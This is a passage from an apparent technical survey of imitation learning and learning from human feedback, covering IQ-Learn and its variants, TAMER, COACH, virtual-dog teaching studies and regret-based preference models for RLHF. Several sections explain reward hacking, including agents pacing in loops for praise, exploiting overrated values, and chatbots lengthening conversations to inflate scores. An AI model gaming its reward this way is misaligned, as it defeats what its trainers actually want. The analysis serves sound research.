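| Task | Best earlier method tested | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
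| Half-Cheetah | 4,081 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,108 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

Given 20 demonstrations on Atari games, IQ-Learn scored three to seven times as high as SQIL, an earlier method, on a scale where random play is 0 and the expert is 1. It matched the expert at Space Invaders and came close at Pong and Breakout. In the simple Acrobot task, it reached expert level from one demonstration without acting in the environment.

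The recovered rewards on Hopper had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. This is consistent with the proofs of ambiguity, because the penalty selects one of the many rewards that fit the demonstrations, and on Hopper that reward happened to track the simulator's closely. The correlation is little evidence of how the recovered reward would behave on a robot with a different body.

### Unstable and inflated values

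Later researchers found that IQ-Learn was less reliable than these scores suggest. On continuous tasks, its code penalises large rewards on both the expert's and the learner's steps, although the derivation covers only the expert's. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) showed in *LS-IQ* that this change pulls the implied reward towards a fixed positive number on the expert's steps and a fixed negative one on the learner's, which are 1 and −1 with typical settings.

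If γ is 0.99, following the expert forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and staying off the expert's path forever is worth −100. Stepping back onto the path and staying there is worth −1 + 0.99 × 100 = 98, so the learner comes to recover from mistakes. But IQ-Learn counts everything after the end of a run as zero. If a robot expects −100 from continuing to stumble, falling over and ending the run has a higher value. In a test, a moving point had to reach a green area and avoid a red one that ended the run. The expert never entered the red area, but IQ-Learn's agent often failed to reach the green one.

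LS-IQ assigns the correct value of −100 to the end of a learner's failed run, and with this change the agent solved the task. It also limits training targets to the range from −100 to 100, so an error in one state can't grow as it spreads to others, and it sets the target for every expert action to 100. On six simulated robots, LS-IQ matched or beat the earlier methods. Al-Hafez and colleagues found that the fixed targets helped a lot, but justified them only by intuition. The fixed targets also make the values reflect less of what the expert wants, since a crucial action and a trivial one both get 100.

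In *RIZE*, Karimi and Ebadzadeh (2025) replaced the fixed reward targets with two that adjust during training, one for the expert's steps and one for the learner's. They proved that the best implied reward then stays within a known range, which is 4 to 11 with their initial settings for the Humanoid task. RIZE also learns the whole distribution of possible returns and uses its average as Q.

With three demonstrations, RIZE was the only method in Karimi and Ebadzadeh's tests to reach expert level on Humanoid. IQ-Learn failed, although Garg and colleagues had reported near-expert results from a single demonstration, which suggests that the outcome depends heavily on settings. The older methods' implied rewards kept growing while their performance stayed poor. LS-IQ failed even though it kept its Q-values bounded, so bounding the values was not enough by itself. RIZE also failed on Humanoid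 when it learned an ordinary Q instead of a distribution. Karimi and Ebadzadeh note that IQ-Learn's proof of convergence doesn't cover the penalty used in practice, and they leave a proof for their own method to future work.

The neural network itself can also inflate values. It outputs a value for every action, including actions no expert took, and often overestimates those. *SR-Reward* (Azad, Padar and colleagues, 2025) addresses this in a method that learns an explicit reward from demonstrations. For each state and action, a network predicts which features of the environment the expert will encounter from then on, giving less weight to later encounters. The size of this prediction is the reward, so actions typical of the expert score highly. The reward doesn't depend on the learner's behavior, which removes the instability of adversarial training.

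The program lowers the scores of unfamiliar actions by adding random noise to the expert's states and actions and training the network to give these altered copies less reward. The reduction follows a bell curve with an adjustable width. A copy one width from the original keeps about 37 per cent of its reward, and a copy two widths away keeps about 2 per cent. In a simulated task where a robot hand moves a ball, this training removed much of the reward for noisy versions of expert runs, which the network otherwise scored nearly as high as the originals. SR-Reward also performed competitively with methods that had access to the true reward.

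The correction only works near the demonstrations. Azad and colleagues acknowledge that the network can still overrate actions far from anything the expert did. They therefore recommend the method for learning from a fixed dataset, where the learner can't reach the overrated actions by exploring during training.

### Values for a robot that makes espresso

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger system from the company Physical Intelligence, whose robots fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The system learns values partly from demonstrations but, unlike IQ-Learn, starts from an explicit reward. People label each attempt as a success or a failure. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a failed attempt receives a large extra penalty at the end. For a successful attempt, the value at each moment is therefore minus the number of steps remaining.

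The value model takes camera images and the written instruction as input and predicts this number as a probability distribution over 201 ranges. It is built on a vision-and-language network with 670 million parameters. It is first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots, so at this stage it estimates how much longer a human operator would need.

The program calculates an advantage from two such estimates. If the model predicts 400 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 320, the robot has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50, an advantage of 30. The program labels each recorded action "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task. A larger model learns to produce both kinds of action, given the label. In use it receives the positive label, so it can learn from clumsy actions without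 imitating them.

The robot then practises, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. The program labels all these corrections positive, on the assumption that experts correct well. Both models then train again on the enlarged data. On the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, this practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

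The explicit reward fixes the absolute level of the values, which demonstrations alone leave undetermined, so a value of −400 means 400 steps to go. With this reward, the demonstrators also don't have to be close to optimal. But the designers have to define success, which IQ-Learn tries to infer from demonstrations, and people have to judge every attempt.

### Exploiting a value learned from an expert

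IQ-Learn has no hand-written reward, so a learner can't exploit a carelessly designed bonus, as the bicycle agent did. But each Q implies a reward function, which is still a proxy. Demonstrations constrain this function well only near the states and actions they contain. Elsewhere it depends on how the network generalises. A policy network trained to find actions with high Q will tend to find actions whose Q is too high.

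How much harm this does depends on whether the learner can try the actions it overrates. If IQ-Learn's agent tries one in the environment, that step joins the learner's own samples, and training lowers the action's implied reward. With a fixed data set, nothing corrects the error before the system is put to use. SR-Reward's reward doesn't depend on the learner, which makes training more stable but also prevents exploration from correcting the reward. Physical Intelligence's program limits the problem by labeling only actions that a robot or a person actually took. An error in the value model can still reinforce a bad action, but training doesn't search through untried actions for the one the model rates highest.

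Even a corrected reward makes the learner resemble the expert only in what the record measures. If a camera can't show whether a cup is clean, a robot may copy the movements of washing up and leave the cup dirty. Demonstrations can also contain mistakes, and Garg and colleagues warn that these will carry over to the learner.

Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a reward inferred from demonstrations can fail to capture the task and lead to reward hacking. They prove that a policy learned from only a few demonstrations can, with high probability, do badly under the expert's real reward. Their method keeps a set of rewards under which the expert does well, though not necessarily best. During training, the program repeatedly picks the reward in this set on which the learner falls furthest short of what is possible, and trains the learner to do better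 on it. An exploit that works under one reward then brings little benefit if it fails under another. In their experiments, this method beat standard imitation methods on difficult tasks with few demonstrations and when the environment changed. The protection against reward hacking depends on the set containing at least one reward that captures the task, which can't be confirmed from the demonstrations alone.

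## Learning from praise and criticism of single actions

Some tasks, such as flying a helicopter or steering a robot with many joints, are too hard for most people to demonstrate, but people can still judge an attempt. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) therefore introduces TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a system in which a person watches an agent and presses one key for "good" and another for "bad". The agent learns from these key presses and gets no other reward.

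### From a key press to an action

The program first has to work out which action the trainer meant. People take at least 0.2 seconds to react, and a fast agent may have acted again by then, so the program divides the credit among recent actions according to how likely the trainer is to have meant each one. In Mountain Car, one of the test tasks, a car rocks back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. The agent acts about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer's delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If the trainer presses a key just as an action ends, that action is too recent to get any credit. The one before it gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each.

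The program then fits a model that predicts the trainer's feedback for any action in any state. If the model predicts 0.2 for the credited actions and the trainer gives 1, the error is 0.8, and the program adjusts the model slightly to reduce it. If the trainer gives no feedback, the program leaves the model unchanged, because the trainer may have looked away or be satisfied.

The agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback in its current state. It doesn't need to experiment at random, because the trainer keeps criticising a bad action until its predicted feedback falls below that of another action, which the agent then tries. This fails if the trainer doesn't know about a good action.

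The agent makes this greedy choice because a trainer who calls an action good has already considered what it leads to. The feedback therefore resembles an action value more than a reward. By contrast, an ordinary reinforcement learner that gets a single reward at the end of a chess game has to work out which moves led to it.

TAMER fails if the trainer doesn't look ahead. Suppose a trainer in the corridor gives exactly the task's reward, −1 for each step and 10 for reaching the goal. In squares 1 and 2, the model predicts −1 for both directions, so the agent has no reason to go right. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) found that TAMER did badly on this kind of feedback in a simulated grid of 100 squares.

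Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and nineteen trained them on Mountain Car. At least a quarter of the trainers in each task couldn't program. By their third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while the best of the other methods that Knox and Stone list cleared about 5 at that stage. But some of those methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Most trainers stopped by the fifth game because they thought they couldn't improve the agent any further. In Mountain Car, a well-tuned standard learner caught up after about five attempts. Human feedback made early learning much faster, but the agent's final skill depended on what the trainer could teach.

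### Pacing in front of the door

A designer could instead give the same feedback to an ordinary reinforcement-learning program, which tries to collect as much of it as possible over time. Suppose the corridor ends at a door, and the trainer gives +1 for each step towards it and −0.5 for each step back. The run ends when the agent goes through the door.

An agent that walks straight out from square 1 collects 3. Each time it steps back from square 3 to square 2 and then forward again, it gains another 0.5. If it does this ten times before leaving, it collects 8, and if it never leaves, its total grows without limit.

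Discounting doesn't necessarily help. With γ at 0.9, an agent in square 3 gets 1 for leaving, while stepping back and then pacing forever is worth

−0.5 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.1

Pacing back and forth earns a higher discounted return than walking out whenever γ is above about 0.82. The trainer could prevent pacing by giving −1 for a step back, as in potential-based shaping. TAMER avoids it without any change to the feedback, because the agent chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback. In every square, the model predicts +1 for stepping right and −0.5 for stepping left, so the agent keeps stepping right until it is out.

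In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone called such loops "positive circuits" and traced them to people's tendency to give more positive than negative reward. These loops are a case of reward hacking, like the bicycle-riding agent's riding in circles.

### How people train a virtual dog

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested whether people give feedback that creates such loops. They used a grid of nine squares with a dog in the bottom left corner and a house in the top right. A path ran up the left side and along the top, and the other four squares were a garden. Thirty-nine people each watched 24 different dogs take a single step. They responded to each step on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding and praise in between. Their goal was to teach the dogs to reach the house by the path.

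A dog could exploit this feedback by walking up the path, cutting down through the garden and returning to the start. People punished the two steps into the garden but praised the other four, and their responses to the whole loop added up to +1.20 on average. Of the 39 people, 35 said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

The longer study by Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, reports the same experiment and adds others. One tested whether words of praise encouraged people to treat the scale as communication. Forty people used a scale with only physical rewards and punishments, and forty used one with only words. At least 35 people in each group created a loop that a dog could exploit.

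People kept praising correct steps even after a dog had learned the task. In another experiment, 37 people trained a single dog that improved over several days, whatever feedback they gave. On the last day it walked the loop and still earned +0.67 on average. When 41 other people saw seven perfect days first, the average was +0.19, which was not reliably different from zero, but they still praised the correct steps along the path.

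Three further studies, each with 180 people, used programs that learned from the feedback. Some maximised the total feedback, while others treated each piece of feedback as evidence about which behaviour the teacher wanted. All of them learned to stay on the path, but only those that treated feedback as evidence learned to enter the house reliably, because the others kept going back for more praise. People didn't reduce their praise for the intermediate steps when a program exploited it. Programs that planned ahead were harder to teach than those that learned by trial and error, because they were better at finding loops that earned repeated praise.

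The reward-maximising programs were able to learn the task. All of them eventually did when a simulated teacher rewarded only entering the house, and punished stepping into the garden or walking backwards. Human teachers rarely gave feedback of this kind.

In the first experiment, only 15 of the 39 people broadly praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 praised any step onto the path, even one away from the house. A reward-maximising dog could exploit this second group's feedback by walking back and forth. A greedy agent would also struggle, because the feedback gives it little reason to prefer one direction. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have meant to teach "stay on the path" first and the rest later.

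### Praise that depends on what the agent already does

TAMER's model assumes that trainers give the same action roughly the same feedback throughout training. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, and MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. In the first two rounds, some people saw a bad dog that walked straight through those squares, others an alright dog that took a safe but slow route, and others a good dog that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the slow route.

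People rated the first step of that route on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 from those who had seen the bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen the alright dog and −10.8 from those who had seen the good dog. People praised the step when it was an improvement and criticised it otherwise.

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that a trainer's praise and criticism of single actions resemble the advantage, Q minus V, under the agent's current policy. Suppose three actions are worth 2, 5 and 9. If the agent nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about +3, so the trainer praises it. Once the agent nearly always takes the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about −4, so the trainer criticises it. The best action's advantage falls from about 7 to about 0 as the agent adopts it, so praise for it fades.

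Their learning method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), changes the policy directly. After an action *a* in state *s* receives feedback *f*, the program updates the numbers θ that define the policy:

change in θ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here α sets the size of the change, and the last term is the direction that makes the action more likely. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence leaves the policy unchanged. Many reinforcement-learning programs use a similar rule but train a second model, called a critic, to estimate the advantage. COACH replaces the critic with feedback from a person. If that feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to one that no small change can improve.

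Under this rule, an agent keeps a good habit after the trainer stops praising it. An agent trained with TAMER can lose the habit if the praise merely becomes weaker. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many quick rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer then gave it a single reward, and it drove forward. That reward was smaller than the model had predicted, so the program lowered its score for staying still below its score for driving forward. With COACH, any praise for staying still makes the robot more likely to stay still.

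The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, but only the three simplest with TAMER. This is weak evidence about ordinary users, because the only trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used techniques that suit COACH.

Human feedback also differs from the advantage. An alright dog that takes its usual route has an advantage of zero, but people gave it −18.3, as if they were also comparing it with the best route. No action has a positive advantage under the best policy, so if feedback matched the advantage, a loop could never earn a positive total reward once the agent had learned the task. But Ho and colleagues' teachers were still praising correct steps after seven perfect days.

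These differences matter if a program passes praise back to earlier actions. Shah and colleagues showed that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy if the trainer gives plain rewards, or labels of 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, because it doesn't discount later feedback properly. They proposed a variant, E-COACH, and proved that it converges for these kinds of feedback as well as for advantages. E-COACH credits each new piece of feedback to every earlier action in the run, so it changes the policy to increase the discounted sum of feedback. This is safe with true advantages, because later advantages average zero. But if the trainer gives +1 for each step towards the door and −0.5 for each step back, the program can again learn to pace back and forth.

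The proof for correct and incorrect labels assumes that feedback never stops. An agent that is always correct then collects 1 at every step, and no loop can collect more. In the corridor, the correct agent leaves after three steps and collects nothing more, while an agent that paces back and forth collects 1 every other step forever.

### What it costs to avoid the loop

The loop disappears if the program treats feedback as a judgement of the action just taken and ignores praise the agent could collect later. TAMER does this by choosing actions greedily, and COACH does it if it applies each response only to the action the trainer meant. TAMER can reuse old feedback but has trouble when the trainer's standards change. COACH can handle changing standards, but its feedback goes out of date, because praise for a clumsy agent's first improvement is a poor guide to what a skilled agent should do.

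In *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022) used simulated teachers to train a reward model on advantages of this kind. The resulting agents had to reach a goal without entering forbidden rooms. Agents that gave weight to the distant future reached the goal but often entered those rooms, while short-sighted agents avoided the rooms but rarely reached the goal. Feedback based on comparing each action with ideal behaviour, regardless of the agent's current policy, worked better.

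A trainer also has to know the agent's current policy to give feedback relative to it. In Ho and colleagues' experiment with the improving dog, people's ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with the truth, but their ratings of its daily improvement had a correlation of only 0.44. The task was very simple. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have paid less attention to whether users can tell if their feedback improved an agent.

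Silence is another difficulty because some trainers use it as a signal (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014), but TAMER and COACH learn nothing from it. *Teaching is a Process* (2026), a study of how people teach robots, found five kinds of teaching signal, including judging an action, correcting it and deliberately not intervening. People may hold back to encourage the robot's independence or to check what it has learned. Feedback may also concern something other than the last action. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a person may be correcting the agent's idea of the goal, stating a general preference or setting limits on the help they want. It warns against treating these signals as interchangeable, but a trainer who has only a "bad" button can't show which one they mean.

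The main drawback is that the agent depends on the trainer's foresight. If a trainer praises a move that looks good but leads to trouble, a greedy agent will make that move without planning ahead to discover the mistake. The agent also doesn't learn what the trainer ultimately wants, so, like the robot that learned "right is good", it needs new training if the door moves.

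## Comparisons that reveal advantage, not reward

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that praise for a single action resembles that action's advantage. In preference learning, people choose between two short segments of behaviour, and the standard formula assumes that their choice depends on the reward collected in each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argued that people instead judge how good the decisions in each segment are.

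### Two formulas for the same choice

In the main example, an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. In one segment the agent moves away from the goal for two steps, and in the other it moves towards the goal for two steps. Both segments have a total reward of −2, so the standard formula gives each an equal chance of being preferred, although most people would presumably pick the second.

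*Regret* measures how far an action falls short of the best one available. It equals V − Q under the best policy, which is the negative of the advantage. A step away from the goal loses 1 point and adds a step to the remaining path, so its regret is 2. The first segment has a regret of 4, and the second has 0.

The regret model keeps the logistic curve but adds up advantages instead of rewards:

- Standard model: P(first chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)), where R₁ and R₂ are the segments' total rewards.
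- Regret model: P(first chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(A₂ − A₁)), where A₁ and A₂ are the segments' total advantages under the best policy.

With totals of −4 and 0, the regret model predicts that people choose the steps towards the goal 98 per cent of the time.

If the result of every action is certain, the values of the states in between cancel, as in reward shaping. A segment's total advantage is then its reward plus the value of its last state minus the value of its first. The regret model therefore depends on both the reward and whether the agent's prospects improved. In another example, one car speeds towards a brick wall, while a second car scrapes the wall as it escapes a crash. The scrape lowers the second car's reward, so the standard formula ranks the car that is about to crash higher.

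When chance affects the result, the regret model scores a segment by the quality of its decisions, regardless of luck. For example, buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even in a segment where the ticket wins.

### What unlimited comparisons could settle

Knox and colleagues proved that when choices between segments are based on regret, an unlimited number of them is enough to identify every optimal policy. Segments with zero regret rank above all others, and the actions in them are exactly the optimal ones. More than one reward function can fit the choices, but every one that fits has the same optimal policies as the true reward function.

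The standard model doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a gamble is equally likely to win 11 or lose 10. The gamble is worth taking, but it wouldn't be if the prize were 9. A person who always picks the segment with more reward ranks winning above safety and safety above losing whether the prize is 11 or 9, so their choices don't show whether the gamble is worth taking. A person who chooses by regret prefers the gamble when the prize is 11, even in a segment where it loses, and prefers the safe action when the prize is 9.

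Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy, but no choice between two equally long segments can reveal the constant, because it adds the same amount to both totals. In the corridor, adding 2 to every reward changes the reward for each step from -1 to 1, and a robot that maximises the new total should never leave.

### Choices in a delivery game

To find out which formula describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants learned a game in which a van crosses a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either ends the run. Each move costs 1 or 2 dollars depending on the road surface, while coins bring small gains and roadblocks small losses. The participants drove the van themselves, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of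 segments and chose one from each pair. After the researchers removed those who had misunderstood the task or were not attentive enough, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

They scored each formula by its average loss, which is lower when the formula gives a higher probability to the choices people made. Guessing at even odds has a loss of 0.69, while the standard formula had a loss of 0.62 and the regret formula 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 50, 54 and 57 per cent for the choice a person made, so the regret formula was better but still left much of people's behaviour unexplained.

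A second, more direct test compared choices among pairs with the same difference in reward. People still tended to choose the segment in which the van's prospects improved more, as the regret formula predicts. The standard formula can't explain this preference.

The researchers also learned reward functions from the choices. With several hundred choices or more, both formulas led to nearly optimal driving. With about 20 to 90 choices, the regret formula did so more often. The researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the standard formula, and without those pairs it led to worse driving than choosing actions at random.

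### An advantage function with the wrong name

Most preference learning still uses the standard formula, and it often works well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offered an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. Both formulas add up one number per step and put the difference between the totals through the same curve. Training finds the numbers that best fit the choices. If people choose by regret, those numbers are advantages under the best policy, even though the designers call them rewards.

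The designers then usually train a system to maximise the supposed reward. If the advantages are exact, this does no harm. Knox and colleagues proved that whenever the highest reward available in every state is exactly 0, the best policies are those that always take an action with the highest immediate reward. The proof is short:

1. No action pays more than 0, so no run can total more than 0.
2. Every state has an action that pays 0, so the system can always achieve a total of 0.
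3. The best achievable value is therefore 0 in every state, and Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × 0 = r(s, a).

Exact advantages meet the condition because the best action in any state has an advantage of 0. The actions with the highest advantage are also the best actions under the true reward, so the best policies stay the same even if the designers choose the wrong discount factor.

Using the advantage as a reward is the same as shaping the true reward with V as the potential. Knox and colleagues found that a standard learner needed less experience with the advantage than with the true reward, even when the advantages were estimated from 100,000 simulated choices. But this extra training is unnecessary, because choosing the action with the highest advantage already gives the best policy.

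More broadly, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) proved in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that exact advantages measured against any fixed policy, good or bad, rank all policies just as the true reward does. Exact advantages also don't create loops. A lap ends where it began, so the values cancel and only the true reward remains. For example, going from square 2 to square 3 and back has advantages of 0 and −2, which add up to the same total as the true rewards of −1 for each step.

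### A lap worth four points

Learned advantages are never exact, and one kind of error is especially likely. As with rewards, adding a constant to every advantage doesn't change the predicted choice between segments of equal length, so the constant in the learned numbers is arbitrary. Suppose that training happens to add 3:

| Square | Exact, right | Exact, left | Learned, right | Learned, left |
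|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |

If a robot uses the learned numbers as reward, it earns 3 + 3 = 6 by walking out from square 2. If it steps right and back again, it earns 3 + 1 = 4 and ends up where it started. Two of these round trips earn 8, which is more than leaving earns, and the robot can repeat them forever. Only severe discounting prevents this. From square 3, pacing back and forth earns more than leaving whenever γ is above about 0.46.

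A robot that chooses greedily walks straight out, because stepping right has the higher score in every square and adding 3 to every score doesn't change that. Both robots have the same learned function with the same error, but only the one that adds up its scores over time can exploit the error.

The opposite error causes problems in tasks meant to continue indefinitely, such as patrolling a building. If every lap seems to lose points, a system that uses the numbers as reward will try to end the run.

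Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid tasks. In a third of them, the best behaviour was to keep moving forever. They generated choices with the regret formula and learned advantages from 10, 100 or 1,000 of those choices. They then compared acting greedily on the advantages with using them as a reward. They also varied the length of the segments and whether the simulated people made mistakes, for a total of 1,080 runs.

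Their prediction depended on the most rewarding loop in each task. A system that uses the numbers as reward will never end the run if that loop's total is positive, and will end it if the total is negative. Using the numbers as reward should therefore do worse than choosing greedily when this tendency is wrong for the task, but may do better when it happens to be right. The two uses performed differently in only 75 runs, and the prediction was correct in 73 of those. In the other two runs, both uses did nearly as well as possible.

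So the confusion was usually harmless in these tasks, which helps explain why the standard method has succeeded. But Knox and colleagues couldn't say what determines whether the best loop is positive or negative, so a designer can't tell in advance whether a system will try to prolong its task or end it early.

### Giving the finished run a score of zero

Their proposed fix is to extend the data past the end of each run. The program treats the agent as waiting in the final state, earning 0 at every step, and includes some of these waiting steps in the segments that people compare.

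Comparisons that include waiting steps can reveal the added constant. Suppose one segment shows the robot leaving from square 3 and then waiting for two steps, while another shows it walking out from square 1. Both contain only best actions, so a person who chooses by regret is equally likely to choose either. If 3 is added to every real step but not to the waiting steps, the totals are 3 and 9, and the formula predicts that people choose the second segment more than 99 per cent of the time. Training has to reduce the constant to match the even split in people's choices.

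In 30 random grid tasks, the waiting steps moved the highest learned advantage in each state closer to 0, though not exactly to 0. This greatly improved systems that used the learned advantages as reward, and made no noticeable difference to systems that chose the action with the highest advantage. Knox and colleagues warn that even with this fix, training often leaves an arbitrary bias towards ending a run or prolonging it.

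A designer could instead subtract the highest number in each state from all the numbers there, so that the maximum is 0. In the 90 small tasks, the two uses then performed identically. The researchers still advise against the subtraction, because it can ruin the result if people actually choose by reward. In the corridor, the true rewards in squares 1 and 2 are −1 in both directions, so after the subtraction every step gives a reward of 0. Reaching the goal also gives 0, so the robot has no reason to go there. A designer who is sure that people choose by regret doesn't need the subtraction, since greedy choice is simpler.

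Another solution is to remove the separate reward function. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) replaces the advantage in the regret formula with the log-probability that the policy gives to the action, which equals the advantage in the slightly random model behind IQ-Learn. The program can then adjust the policy directly until it predicts people's choices. This requires no reinforcement learning, so there is no reward total that a system could increase by going in circles. Later work, such as *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), builds on this approach.

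### Fine-tuned chatbots as greedy choosers

Knox and colleagues also applied their argument to chatbots such as ChatGPT, which developers train to score highly on a reward model fitted to people's choices between answers. Each answer counts as a single action, and the person's next message produces the next state.

The developers do this one prompt at a time. If the scores are rewards, this is odd, because a conversation has many turns and the chatbot should be trained to maximize reward over the later ones too. Treating each answer on its own amounts to setting γ to 0, and Knox and colleagues point out that the developers don't explain this choice.

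Ignoring later turns makes sense if the scores are advantages, as they are under the regret reading. An advantage already includes an answer's effect on the rest of the conversation, so the best answer is the one with the highest advantage, whatever γ is. The chatbot therefore needn't be short-sighted, even though the code is the same under both readings.

It also identifies a risk in extending the method. If developers trained a chatbot to maximise the sum of its scores over a whole conversation, an added constant would matter again. If every answer scored 3 points too high, the chatbot would increase its total by making the conversation longer.

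The argument about chatbots is theoretical, since all the experiments used grid tasks. The choice is also greedy only at the level of whole answers. A chatbot writes each answer piece by piece, and developers commonly use reinforcement learning to train it to write answers that score well. This training can still lead to answers that the scoring model overrates, even though it can't exploit a loop between turns.

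### What people would have to know

The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best actions, or at least that their mistakes are random. Marklund and Van Roy give an example in which the mistakes are systematic. A robot has to reach a treasure on the right side of a grid. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, and therefore prefers segments in which it goes left. A program that knows the true layout, and assumes that the person knows it too, concludes that the person wants the robot on the left for its own sake.

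They propose a formula that adds up the rewards in a segment and the person's estimate of the value of its last state. The program learns the rewards and the estimates separately, so a false belief can show up in the estimates without distorting the rewards. In a simulated grid of 25 squares, two people had the same goal, but only one of them believed that robots could pass through the outer walls. The program recovered nearly the same reward function from both, although it needed about 15,000 comparisons of very short segments to do so accurately.

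This works only if people choose in the way the new formula describes. Marklund and Van Roy show that none of the three formulas reliably recovers what people want if they choose by regret and are wrong about the environment. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), which deals with systems that treat the value of a state as reward, uses a similar model of choice.

People may also misjudge the agent's abilities. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if people choose it because they expect perfect driving and the trained car is less skilled, it may go over the edge. The researchers therefore measure advantage against the policy people expect the agent to have, instead of the best one.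 In their human study, changing what people believed about the agent's abilities significantly changed their choices. Their simulations also showed that feedback is often more useful when people don't assume a perfect agent.

These beliefs affect whether it is better to choose greedily by the learned advantages or to use them as reward. Suppose people expect a clumsy driver and so prefer the long, safe road to the short road by the cliff, but the car can drive perfectly. A greedy car will take the long road, because people's judgement of the cliff road already includes the crashes they expect. By Marklund and Van Roy's theorem, exact advantages still rank whole policies correctly, so a car that used them as reward could discover that it can take the short road. Greedy choice is safer when the learned advantages contain a constant error, but it depends more on what people believe about the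 agent.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, also object that people may not know the best policy. In their formula, people add up the rewards in a segment and then estimate what will follow if the agent keeps behaving the same way. A person then needs only to imagine the agent continuing like this to prefer steps towards a goal over steps away from it. Their training method did better than earlier ones in most tests on simulated robots and a language model, especially in long tasks, but this doesn't show that people choose this way.

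### Newer tests with people

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, returned to the delivery game and added a similar game with a spaceship. Their main aim was to find out whether designers can get people to choose by a particular formula. But each experiment also included a control group that the researchers did not try to influence, and these groups provide a new test of the regret model. The table shows how often each formula, without any randomness, picked the segment that people chose:

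| Control group | People | Regret | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery game, asked which segment "shows better behavior" | 42 | 55.9% | 48.6% |
| Delivery game, asked which path they prefer (training experiment) | 10 | 68.8% | 53.7% |
| Delivery game, asked which path they prefer (wording experiment) | 9 | 69.9% | 54.8% |
| Spaceship game | 10 | 72.9% | 60.0% |

Regret did better every time, but three of the groups were very small, and in the largest group it was right only slightly more often than chance. The participants also knew the true rewards, unlike people who rate a chatbot's answers. Because the two segments in a pair always began in the same state, the regret formula and the one proposed by Marklund and Van Roy make the same predictions here for anyone who estimates values correctly. The results are therefore evidence that people look beyond the reward in a segment, but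 not that they use regret in particular.

Another experiment added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, so that a good decision could have a bad result. A formula that includes the effect of luck predicted 67.8 per cent of the control group's choices, and regret predicted 65.9 per cent. The group had ten people, so this small difference doesn't settle whether people judge the decision or its result.

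The researchers could also change how people chose. Displaying each segment's regret raised the regret formula's accuracy from 55.9 to 75.8 per cent, and displaying the total reward instead raised the standard formula's accuracy from 48.6 to 75.3 per cent. Teaching people to use one of the formulas had similar effects within the delivery game. But when they then moved to the spaceship game, only the training in total reward carried over. People taught about regret found it harder to concentrate than those taught about total reward, although they agreed more with the rule they had learned.

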